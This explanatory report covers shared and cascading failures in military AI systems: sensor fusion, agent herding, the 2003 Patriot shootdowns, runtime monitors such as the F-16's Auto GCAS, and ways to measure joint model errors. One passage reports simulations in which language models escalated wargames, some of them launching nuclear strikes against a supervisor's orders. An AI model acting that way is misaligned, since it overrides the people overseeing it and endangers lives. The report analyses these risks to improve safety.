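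In September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported five American missiles, one after another. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, declared it a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered all five reports (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Because the reports had the same cause, they were weaker evidence of an attack than they seemed.

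Two image models that share a camera do some separate work, so the second report adds evidence, but less than an independent report would. Suppose each model labels 80% of hostile objects and 10% of friendly ones as hostile, so that one "hostile" report multiplies the odds that an object is hostile by eight. If both models label 70% of hostile objects and 5% of friendly ones as hostile, their agreement multiplies the odds by 14, rather than the 64 that independent reports would give. The screen should then show a 61% probability that the object is hostile.

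Engineers who work on data fusion, which combines reports from several sources, have two main remedies. One is to tag each report with the sensor, time and measurement behind it, so the fusion program can count each measurement once, even when two reports only partly overlap. Suppose the radar echo multiplies the odds by 8. One model combines it with a camera image that triples the odds, and another combines it with an infrared image that doubles them, so their reports multiply the odds by 24 and 16. Treating the reports as independent counts the echo twice and gives a chance of 98%. Dividing by 8 to remove the second count leaves a factor of 48 and a chance of 84%.

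Tags work only if every program passes them on. A language model that merges six reports into one paragraph can easily drop them, and an ally's system may never have attached any. Tags also can't show that two models learned the same mistakes from the same training data.

The other remedy is to combine reports without assuming that they are independent. When the reports are probabilities, the fusion program can average them instead of adding up their evidence. Two copies of the 47% report then give a combined 47%. But two independent reports of 47% also give 47%, even though together they justify 88%.

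For positions, engineers use a method called covariance intersection. Each estimate comes with a covariance matrix, P, which describes how uncertain it is in each direction. If the estimates from sensors A and B are independent, the covariance of the combined estimate is given by

P⁻¹ = P_A⁻¹ + P_B⁻¹.

Covariance intersection uses weights that add up to one:

P⁻¹ = wP_A⁻¹ + (1 − w)P_B⁻¹, with w between 0 and 1.

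If two reports each place a drone to within 100 metres, the formula that assumes independent errors gives a combined uncertainty of 71 metres, which is too small if one report is a copy of the other. Covariance intersection keeps it at 100. It can still reduce uncertainty when sensors have different strengths. Suppose a radar measures distance to within 10 metres but sideways position only to within 100, and a camera does the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives about 14 metres in both directions, compared with 10 if the errors are known to be independent.

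Covariance intersection protects against an unknown overlap between the reports, but not against a sensor whose reported uncertainty is too low. In the power-line example, it would have combined the tracker's false position with other data as if that position belonged to a real object.

### Loops, persuasion and updates

In a chain, errors travel one way, but designers often let models influence each other. At the airfield, a radar detection might lower the image model's threshold in that part of the sky, so that the model reports fainter objects. If that report then raises the radar classifier's estimate, and the higher estimate lowers the image threshold again, one radar echo can raise the system's estimate from 47% to 88% and then to 98%.

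How much an error grows in a loop depends on how much of it returns on each pass. If half returns, the total error levels off at twice the original. If 90% returns, it levels off at ten times the original, and if all of it returns, it keeps growing until something else stops it. A safer design uses the radar's estimate to point the camera but not to change how the image model scores the picture.

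Agents, meaning language models that carry out parts of a task and exchange messages, can also persuade each other of a wrong answer. Suppose several agents judge in turn whether an object is a drone, after reading the earlier answers. Each would be right 70% of the time on its own, and their errors are independent. If the first two agree, a sensible third agent should go along with them even if its own evidence points the other way, because two opinions outweigh one, and so should every agent after it. The first two are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they differ, the third and fourth agents start the process again. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer in 9 out of 58 cases, or 15.5%, however many agents join.

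If fifteen such agents answered separately and then voted, the vote would be wrong only 5% of the time. Economists call it herding when agents follow the answers they have already seen, and it can happen even if no agent is gullible. The simplest protection is to record each agent's answer before it sees the others' and to use those first answers in the vote.

An update can make the whole system worse even when it improves the model. Bloomfield and colleagues' retrained network had a different problem, because the update introduced new mistakes. Suppose the drone detector's maker releases a version that finds more drones but gives lower scores, so that a typical distant drone now gets 0.45 instead of 0.6. The maker's tests use a new threshold of 0.4 and show an improvement. The airfield's software still discards everything below 0.5, so the tracker stops receiving distant drones. A changed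 label can do similar damage if a later program looks for "drone" and the new version outputs "quadcopter".

### Errors measured in teams of language models

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that a language-model agent typically accepts a flawed input that a human colleague might question, and that a small early error then grows at each step. Later measurements have produced more mixed results.

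In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including vaccines and the Roman Empire. The agents were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. The researchers split each answer into single claims and followed the claims from one agent to the next. They also scored each answer for unsupported content, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), using both a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgement.

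| What happened to a claim at the next agent | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| False claim kept | 21.3% |
| False claim weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| False claim made worse | 7.3% |
| True claim spoiled or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Errors were more likely to shrink than to grow. In the three-agent chains, the average score for unsupported content fell from 0.42 at the first agent to 0.27 at the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%, partly because the later agents removed or spoiled some true claims. For a military chain, the 21.3% of claims that stayed false is probably more worrying than the 7.3% that got worse, because an error can reach the commander without growing.

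The improvement, a lower final score, may be partly due to the order of the models. The published averages for GPT-5.3 match those for the first position to six decimal places, and the averages for LLaMA match those for the third. GPT-5.3 therefore seems to have always gone first and LLaMA third in the main experiment, so the lower final score might reflect the model and not the extra review. In a separate test of all six orders, chains ending with LLaMA had the lowest final scores (0.263 and 0.271) and chains ending with GPT-5.3 had the highest (0.326 and 0.338). But even GPT-5.3 did better in last place than in first, where it scored 0.42, so reading earlier answers probably helped.

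Each later agent received the original question along with all the earlier answers, so it had a chance to notice a mistake. The airfield's language model doesn't have that chance when it receives only a line reading "drone, 90%". A chain that hides the original evidence will probably correct fewer errors than these agents did.

How the agents are organised may matter too. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with teams given the same total reasoning budget. It reports an "error amplification" factor, set at 1 for a single agent. The factor was 17.2 for agents that worked separately, 7.8 for agents that coordinated among themselves, 5.1 for a hybrid arrangement and 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator.

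Across 260 configurations, the study found no detectable relationship between the amplification factor and performance, so a factor of 17.2 probably does not mean 17 times as many wrong final answers. Dividing a fixed budget among agents also leaves each one less capacity for reasoning, which the study concludes becomes a severe limit beyond three or four agents. Some of the extra errors may therefore come from smaller budgets rather than from agents passing on mistakes.

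*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the same figures alongside a theorem about agents that divide a job into independent subtasks. If one surviving error spoils the result, a team of n agents can fail at most n times as often as one agent. Five agents that are each wrong 5% of the time would fail as a team on 22.6% of jobs, or about 4.5 times as often as one agent. If a coordinator caught 80% of their errors, the rate would fall to 4.9%. Under this theorem, a team would need at least 18 agents to fail 17.2 times as often as one. The measured factor of 17.2 is therefore probably a different quantity and can't serve as a failure rate for a military system. The ranking still suggests that having a coordinator check the agents' work helps.

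In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict where errors will spread. They gave teams of agents built on three Qwen models the same question with and without a planted error. The teams used six arrangements, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a loop. In some runs every agent that read the shared input saw the error, and in others only one did. For each agent, they measured how much the error changed its input and how much its output changed in response. They then combined these measurements along the paths between agents to predict the change in the final answer.

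The predicted ranking of how strongly different set-ups responded had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. This is useful because a test of final answers alone can't distinguish a team that never made an error from one that made an error and happened to correct it. Giving extra documents to the agent the method picked out raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points compared with giving no documents at all, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from picking the right agent.

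All these experiments used written questions, mostly about general knowledge. They show that errors can persist through several agents and that access to the original evidence may help remove them, but they don't measure how often errors would persist in a chain that starts with a camera.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The closest military case comes from the American Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its computers classified radar tracks by rules that engineers had written, not by machine learning. The case is still relevant because wrong classifications passed through a largely automatic system, and other equipment that might have exposed them could not do so effectively.

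Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first. If so, this was a cascade between two weapons, because the pilot acted on evidence created by the battery's error.

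According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command's own investigation of the Tornado shootdown blamed a faulty transponder, the radio that answers a coded challenge to show that an aircraft is friendly. The investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed the existing rules and believed they were firing in self-defence. Neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder answers the challenge, so the system had lost the one signal that would have distinguished them.

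The Defense Science Board found that the identification system had performed very poorly across the campaign, as it had in many training exercises. It also found that the allies' air-defence systems did not share a reliable picture of the sky. Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships all tracked aircraft, but they lacked the communication links and the means to match one another's tracks. The board said a battery could be "very much alone". Other sensors might have contradicted a wrong track, but this redundancy could not help a crew that did not receive their data.

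The crews were also poorly placed to question the computer. MIT Technology Review describes a control station that showed the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, and an icon doesn't show how close a decision was. The board found that operators had learned to trust the software. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, some of the officers' skills in following other air traffic had atrophied because they had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years.

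Trusting the software was especially risky because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, and with no other information, a "missile" label is more likely to be right than wrong only if the software is over 4,000 times as likely to give it to a real missile as to a friendly flight. This calculation is rough because a battery doesn't see every sortie, but it shows why software with a very low error rate could still get friendly crews killed.

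The automatic design also had benefits. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The board recommended more operator control, a better identification system, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also acknowledged that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes, so nobody can say which of these measures would have saved the three men.

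In *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), the defence analyst Branko Ruzic argues that AI would make an accident like the 2003 Patriot failure worse. He describes that failure as confined to one battery's identification system, whereas an AI model's error would recur on every vehicle that runs the model. He is right about AI models, but the board traced the 2003 incidents to software, training and identification equipment used across the force, so Patriot already had much of the problem he attributes to AI. His example of an AI fusion system that nearly causes a strike on allied troops is hypothetical.

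### How well supported are warnings of rapid escalation?

In June 2026, Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* warned that several models working together in a military network "can amplify risk and produce cascading failures". The article gives no measurement and closely follows Fujimoto and Benz's paper, which argues for arms control and reports no experiment of its own. The paper makes this point in one sentence, which says that using multiple models "could" have these effects and cites a single article.

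That article is Johnson (2021), *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*. Johnson applies Cold War theory to AI and asks how a state might take a step that it considers harmless but its opponent considers serious. He suggests that AI could shorten the time for decisions and make an opponent's intentions harder to read. His argument is plausible but conceptual, and he doesn't measure how often one model's error spreads to another. A reader who found the warning in all three places might mistake one argument for three pieces of evidence. The wording also grew stronger, from "could" in the 2026 paper to "can" in the press.

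Fujimoto and Benz summarise two sets of simulations. In the first, from 2024, five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for imaginary nations. All five escalated conflicts to a statistically significant degree, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In the second, from 2025, researchers tested twelve newer models. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning didn't remove the problem.

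These results are a good reason not to let language models make such decisions. They are weaker evidence about cascades, because the models were choosing actions in a game, and nobody introduced a false detection and tracked it through a network of sensors, classifiers and summaries. The simulations, as Fujimoto and Benz describe them, also don't show how much time a person would have to intervene in a real crisis. Today's models may behave better or worse than those tested.

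*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that escalation could emerge from automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond, without any AI deciding to start a war. The Patriot incidents show that a wrong classification can lead to a launch before anyone corrects the error. But the victims were allies, so the incidents don't show whether an enemy would have retaliated, or how quickly.

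The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) told the US Air Force that its tests must account for cascading effects among AI systems in weapons, command networks and cyber networks. It also found that the Air Force had not yet acquired any modern AI through its standard process for major programmes, except perhaps in secret. That left little operational experience from which to estimate how often such cascades happen. Public estimates for any military network are still hard to find.

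## How can a backup be made to fail differently?

The airfield's buyer can specify in a contract how suppliers build each model, including the data, design, software, people and sensor, but can't specify that the models fail independently. The theory of forced diversity predicts that building the models differently helps when it changes which inputs are hard for each one. Each kind of difference does this only for some kinds of failure.

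### What designers can vary

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) sets out five main ways to make a backup different (training data, type of model, software framework, sensor inputs and hardware) and the failures each one guards against. The paper came from a French working group of engineers from companies such as Airbus, Thales and Renault, and from the defence procurement agency DGA.

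Different **training data** protects against a corrupted or noisy dataset. If someone has tampered with one supplier's photographs, a model trained on other photographs won't learn the same error. This is probably the most useful change for two image models, since it reduced shared errors more than a change of design did in the experiment described earlier. But both datasets may lack a very new drone, and both suppliers may follow the same labelling instructions. Delseny and colleagues argue that a dataset is part of a system's specification, so if the buyer's instructions define "drone" badly, both models will learn the bad definition.

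Using a different architecture for the backup protects against weaknesses specific to one type of model, but not against misleading patterns in the data. In the driving-simulator test, the most complementary pair of models with different architectures shared fewer errors than two versions of YOLO did.

Different **training software** protects against bugs in the tools, such as a faulty image-shrinking routine that might blur small drones out of every picture it processes. Different processors protect against hardware faults. Neither protects against errors the models learn from the data.

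A separate **development team** may not repeat one engineer's misreading of the requirements. But it could still make mistakes that many engineers would make, such as forgetting the 180-degree angle, as more than one student did.

A second sensor of the same kind, such as another camera, protects against a dirty lens, and its slightly different view may make an awkward object easier to recognise, but fog obscures the view of both cameras. A backup that works on a different physical principle, such as a radar, protects against more failures because it doesn't need light. The camera and radar can still fail together if something they share fails, such as a power supply or clock, or if an object is hard for both to detect. A small plastic drone hovering at dusk, for example, may be dim to the camera and return only a weak radar echo.

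Delseny and colleagues warn that the independence of redundant machine-learning components is "difficult to demonstrate". Engineers mostly use machine learning where no conventional method performs as well, so they have few truly different solutions. The group left open how to assess dissimilarity.

### Two networks that read runway signs

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) applied most of these differences to a civil aviation system that finds and reads airport signs in video from an aircraft's forward-facing camera. The system could alert the pilot or brake automatically if the aircraft was about to pass a holding sign without the controller's approval.

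Aviation engineers use design assurance levels (DAL) to set how rigorously they must develop and check a component, with A the strictest. The researchers had already built a single-network version to level D, which covers failures with minor effects. Automatic braking required level C. The researchers ran two level-D networks in parallel and added a monitor to compare them, instead of raising either network to level C.

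| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies objects in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them |
| Core network | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Software | MATLAB | Python, with the PyTorch framework |
| Training images | FlightGear flight simulator | X-Plane flight simulator |

Different people developed the two networks. The requirements also called for different hardware, but the researchers tested the networks only as models, before installation on aircraft computers.

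The monitor passes on the first network's answer if both networks name the same sign and draw roughly the same box around it. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. To compare the boxes, it calculates their intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one box.

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't touch score 0. On the FlightGear test images, the average score was 0.66. The researchers set the threshold at 0.32 so that the system would give an answer more than 95% of the time. Two boxes of equal size reach that threshold when they share slightly less than half their area.

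Dmitriev and colleagues claim level C for the whole system. Of the 23 additional objectives they analysed, they report meeting 14 directly and covering four by testing the network models instead of the final code. They justify the other five by pointing to the two dissimilar networks and the monitor. These five include tracing a network's internal design back to its requirements and showing that the tests cover that design. Engineers have no accepted way to do either for neural networks. The level C claim is the researchers' own assessment, not a certificate from an aviation authority.

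### Different construction is not yet independent failure

The five objectives that rest on the architecture depend on the two networks rarely making the same mistake. Dmitriev and colleagues don't report how often the networks do so. Box overlap can't provide that figure, because if both networks misread a sign in the same way and draw the same box, the IoU is 1 and the monitor passes the error on.

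The threshold doesn't help either, because the researchers chose it to keep the system available rather than to block a known share of errors. They also report an average precision of 100% for the second network on its test images, but a test that produces no errors can't show whether the second network's errors coincide with the first's.

The researchers suggest that the overlap scores fit a normal distribution, and that this is consistent with the networks being dissimilar. But their own analysis fitted a beta distribution. They also give a standard deviation of 0.54, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.66. Their fitted curve implies about 0.15. The inference is a more serious problem than these errors, because two nearly identical networks that drew slightly different boxes could produce the same curve.

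The datasets are also less different than they seem. They came from different simulators, but both followed the same requirements, which covered three American airports, four kinds of weather, signs 10 to 16 metres away, and four times of day (dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk). Neither network therefore needed to learn to read a sign at night. Both networks also learned from simulated scenes, and in service both would depend on the same camera.

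The study therefore shows that engineers can build two networks very differently, and that the networks still agree often enough for the system to be usable. It doesn't show that the two networks fail independently. To find out, the researchers would have to count how often both networks fail together on photographs of real airports, including some taken in conditions the requirements don't cover.

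### A trusted checker with a safe fallback

Designers can check a model against a safety limit instead of comparing it with another model. In runtime assurance, a simple, well-tested checker monitors a running system and takes control if the system is about to break the limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes two main parts: a monitor and a backup controller that replaces or modifies unsafe commands. The main controller can be a person, a conventional program or a neural network.

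The checker has to act before the vehicle reaches the limit. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop. If the car is at distance d from the wall, moving at speed v, and can brake at rate a, it is safe only while

d − v²/(2a) ≥ 0.

At 20 metres a second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres a second every second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the checker and brakes take half a second to respond, the car needs 50 metres. The checker lets the main controller drive until the car has close to that distance left to stop in, then brakes.

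The formula doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can verify the checker once and keep it when they replace the main controller. This is attractive for an armed force that expects to change AI models often. But the guarantee holds only if the formula describes the real vehicle well enough. For example, the same brakes may need 80 metres on a wet road. Hobbs and colleagues stress that runtime assurance adds to confidence in the main controller and doesn't replace it.

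### The F-16's ground-collision system

The best-known military example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighters in 2014. It combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital terrain map to predict whether it is about to hit the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

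In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. Hobbs and colleagues report that his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli division gave those figures as a minimum when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. According to the same page, flights into terrain cause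 75% of F-16 fatalities and the system can prevent 98% of them.

These figures come from organisations that developed the system, and they include its rescues but not the crashes it failed to prevent or the times it intervened needlessly. The 98% is a claim about what the system can do, not a measured success rate. Even so, a dozen rescued aircraft is an unusually concrete record for a safety monitor, and far better evidence than exists for two AI models checking each other in a weapon.

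A needless pull-up could ruin an attack run or expose the aircraft to enemy fire. One design rule listed by Air Combat Command, which oversees the US Air Force's fighters, is that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Waiting until the last moment helps the system follow this rule, because a pilot who is flying low on purpose will normally have pulled up by then.

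Auto GCAS supervises a human pilot, so its record supports the arrangement but doesn't show that it works with AI. Newer systems intervene more gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. As the aircraft nears a limit, the system mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, giving the backup increasing weight. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Singletary and colleagues designed it to supervise AI pilots too, but a human flew in these tests.

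Even a simple checker can share a failure with the system it protects. On 6 January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared at night after its pilot reported a mission computer fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that an upgrade had replaced three separate units with this one computer. The aircraft didn't have Auto GCAS, which automatically steers a plane away from the ground, and Taiwan pressed for faster installation. But Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, said in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that the system couldn't have acted if the mission computer had failed, because it uses that computer's data. If he is right, a checker built on different principles would still have failed along with the instruments.

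### Why "is this vehicle a tank?" is harder

Auto GCAS works because its designers could quantify the danger. Altitude is measurable, the terrain is mapped, and the aircraft's position a few seconds ahead can be predicted from physics. The system also has a fallback that is nearly always safer than hitting the ground.

"Tank" has no such number. Delseny and colleagues show the difficulty with the word "pedestrian". A dictionary defines it as a person going on foot, which excludes someone in a wheelchair. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" includes them, but then the engineer has to define "person". Each definition relies on another word that a camera can't measure. Likewise, defining a tank as a tracked, armoured vehicle with a gun in a turret includes many self-propelled howitzers and excludes Sweden's old Strv 103 tank, which had no turret.

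A checker that could reliably tell tanks from other vehicles would have to recognise images at least as well as the model it was checking. In practice it would be a second AI model, so the doubts about shared training data would apply to it too. There is also no safe default action, as pulling up is for an aircraft. Holding fire is safe if the vehicle is a school bus, but may get soldiers killed if it is a tank.

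Simple rules can still reject some wrong answers. A tank can't be two metres long or travel at 200 kilometres an hour, so a rule can reject any "tank" that is too small or too fast. Another rule can block any strike inside a marked hospital compound, whatever label the classifier gives the target. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels 100 vehicles as tanks, and 30 of them are too small or too fast. The size and speed rule catches those 30 every time, provided its measurements are right, but lets the other 70 through. In the earlier example with shared hard objects, a second model would catch about 66 of 100 errors, but only if the enemy didn't change the mix of objects. The rule catches fewer errors but is much easier to predict, and a designer can use both.

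Designers can extend such rules beyond keeping one vehicle from crashing. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing runtime assurance mostly covers matters such as collisions, and proposes checking whether a high-level command would leave a vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and remain within its budget. These limits are broader than altitude, but a program can still check them from positions and quantities, without having to decide what an object is.

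A monitor can also raise an alert if a picture differs too much from those used in training, or if the network's internal activity follows an unfamiliar pattern. This doesn't require a definition of a tank. But Delseny and colleagues considered these methods unproven in 2021, and the network can still mislabel a familiar-looking picture.

### What each option costs

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) compares the main options for systems such as self-driving cars. It gives each option a rough score from 0 to 3 for four kinds of cost, where lower is better.

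| Option | Development work | Hardware | Difficulty | Work after retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a safety monitor | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Use three or more redundant models | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Measure one model's dangerous failure rate | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they cover cost but not how much safety each option adds. The third option only tests whether one model is good enough, so the developer still has to improve the model if it isn't.

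Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that engineers might treat a simultaneous failure of three redundant models as too unlikely to need further protection, as car makers do with some hardware faults. But they question whether AI models can be reliable enough for this, and a simple calculation supports their doubt. Even if their failures were independent, three models that are each wrong 5% of the time would all be wrong on about one object in 8,000, or once every 133 hours at one object a minute.

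**Weight and power** matter little at an airfield with mains electricity, but a lot on a small drone. Suppose a quadcopter uses 200 watts to fly and 15 to run one model. Two more models on their own computers would raise the total from 215 to 245 watts and shorten the flight by about 12%. Running all three on one computer saves weight, but a failure of that computer then affects all three models, and they may have to wait for each other.

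**Delay** depends on the slowest model whose answer the voter needs. YOLOv2 is designed for speed, but the runway system can't confirm its answer until Faster R-CNN finishes. If that takes an extra 100 milliseconds, a drone flying at 50 metres a second travels another five metres. A rule that compares a few numbers adds almost no delay.

A second model adds the most work during maintenance. Each network needs its own data and retraining, and after either changes, testers have to measure the joint failures again. If the backup is a simple monitor, testers still have to check that it works with the changed model, but the monitor's own limits stay the same.

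Even a simple monitor can be hard to install. The Air Force Research Laboratory describes Auto GCAS as a software update, but Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls. FlightGlobal reports that these jets need a special flight-control computer, as well as significant wiring and structural work, and that the work may last until 2028. Taiwan's defence minister has since promised to finish by the end of 2027, according to NOWnews. Adding a monitor is much easier if designers leave room for it from the start.

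A buyer should compare these costs with the cost of improving one model. In the example with shared hard objects, voting among three models reduced the error rate from 5% to 3.7%. If the supplier could get one model to 3.7% by adding photographs of unfamiliar drones at dusk to its training data, that model would match the vote without the extra computers. But the improved model can still have a flaw that nobody has thought to test for, and it would have no backup if that flaw made it fail.

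For the airfield, the cheapest first step is probably a set of simple rules on speed, size and friendly flight plans, which depend least on the image models. The next step would be better training data for weak spots testers already know about. The radar classifier is worth its extra cost if trials confirm that it fails on different objects from the image models. A second image model on the same camera should come last, and only if its supplier can show that it catches errors the other measures miss.

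## How are shared failures measured?

A supplier can show that a second image model catches errors the first one misses only if testers run both models on the same images and keep every result. Accuracy figures from separate tests can't show this.

### Counting the failures of two models

Suppose the airfield's testers give two image models the same 1,000 images, each showing one object, and check every label.

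| | Second model right | Second model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model right | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| First model wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Both models are wrong on 20 of the 1,000 images, a joint failure rate of 2%. If they failed independently, the second would be wrong on 5% of the first one's 50 errors, or 2.5 images. Shared failures are therefore eight times as common as they would be under independence.

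A third model doubles the number of combinations of right and wrong answers from four to eight. Testers need to count all eight, because Chen proved that results for pairs of models don't determine how often all three fail together. They should also record the conditions in which each image was taken and the label each model gave, since marking answers only as right or wrong doesn't show when models made the same error.

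When an image shows several objects, testers should count failures by object rather than by image. Nagao and Machida give the example of a picture with a person, a bike and a dog, shown to two detectors. Both find the person, only one finds the bike, and neither finds the dog. The joint failure rate is 100% if testers count by image, because each detector missed something, but one in three if they count by object, because the dog is the only object both missed.

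Nagao and Machida use two object counts to set limits on how well any vote can perform. The upper limit is the ceiling described earlier, the share of objects that at least one detector gets right. The lower limit is the share that all the detectors get right, because voting keeps those detections. In the 1,000-image example, the lower limit is 92% and the upper limit is 98%. Their formula averages these shares image by image, so a missed drone counts for more when it is alone in the picture than when it is among birds. A buyer who wants every missed drone to count equally would need to add up the objects across all the images before calculating the shares.

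### Error correlation

The joint failure rate doesn't show whether the models fail together more often than chance would predict. Error correlation does. If the models fail on shares p and q of the inputs,

error correlation = (joint failure rate − pq) ÷ √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

In the example, this is (0.02 − 0.0025) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.37. The value is 0 if the models fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same images.

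The share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong is a poor substitute, because accurate models often agree by chance. In the example the share is 94%, but two independent models with the same accuracy would reach 90.5%. *Beyond accuracy* therefore proposed error consistency, which divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (94 − 90.5) ÷ (100 − 90.5), or 0.37. This matches the earlier measure because both models have the same error rate.

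When two models have different error rates, the correlation between their errors can be moderate even if the weaker model makes every error the better one makes. Suppose one model is wrong on 5% of images and a better one on 1%, and the weaker model is wrong on every image the better one gets wrong. The weaker model then never corrects the better one, but the correlation is only 0.44.

Correlation also cannot be calculated when one model never fails in the test. Ron and colleagues had this problem in their missile-defence experiment. Of the 761 pairs of programs written in different languages, 615 included at least one program with no failures, so only 146 pairs had a correlation. In 81 of those, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the 761 pairs never failed together, but someone who read only the correlations would conclude that most were nearly useless as backups.

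The ratio of observed to expected joint failures can mislead too. Ron and colleagues found 419 inputs on which at least two Python programs failed, and the same number for Rust and for Pascal. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been about 24 for the 18 Python programs and fewer than 3 for the 13 Pascal programs. The same count therefore gave a ratio of about 17 for Python and 155 for Pascal. A tester should report the counts along with any ratio.

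### Agreement on the wrong answer

Suppose the two image models gave the same wrong label on 12 of the 20 images that both got wrong. Researchers have several ways of turning such a count into a percentage, and they give very different results.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate | Both wrong ÷ all images | 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2% |
| Identical error rate | Same wrong label ÷ all images | 12 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2% |
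| Agreement when both are wrong | Same wrong label ÷ both wrong | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% |
| Agreement when either is wrong | Same wrong label ÷ at least one wrong | 12 ÷ 80 = 15% |

The identical error rate matters most for a system that acts when its models agree, because it is the share of inputs on which such a system acts on a wrong label. The 60% figure is the kind of measure Kim and colleagues reported for language models.

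Some agreement on wrong labels is due to chance. With three possible labels, models that picked at random between the two wrong ones would match half the time, and 60% is only a little higher. Shuffling the answers between questions can give the right baseline, because it keeps each model's overall tendencies but breaks the link to any particular question. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) did this with three models that answer questions about pictures. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after shuffling.

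*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) criticizes error consistency for treating two different wrong answers as agreement. It proposes CAPA, which counts only matching answers as agreement and subtracts the matches expected by chance. In the example, CAPA is 0.29 and error consistency is 0.37, because CAPA counts the eight images with different wrong labels as disagreements.

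CAPA can also use the models' probabilities. If one model gives "drone" 49% and "bird" 51%, and the other gives the reverse, their top labels differ although their probabilities are almost the same. CAPA scores their agreement at about 0.5 instead of 0. This helps a tester spot disagreements that a tiny change in the image would erase. A voter that receives only the labels can't tell these disagreements from others, so the plain count of labels still describes what the system will do.

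### Predicting which models will fail together

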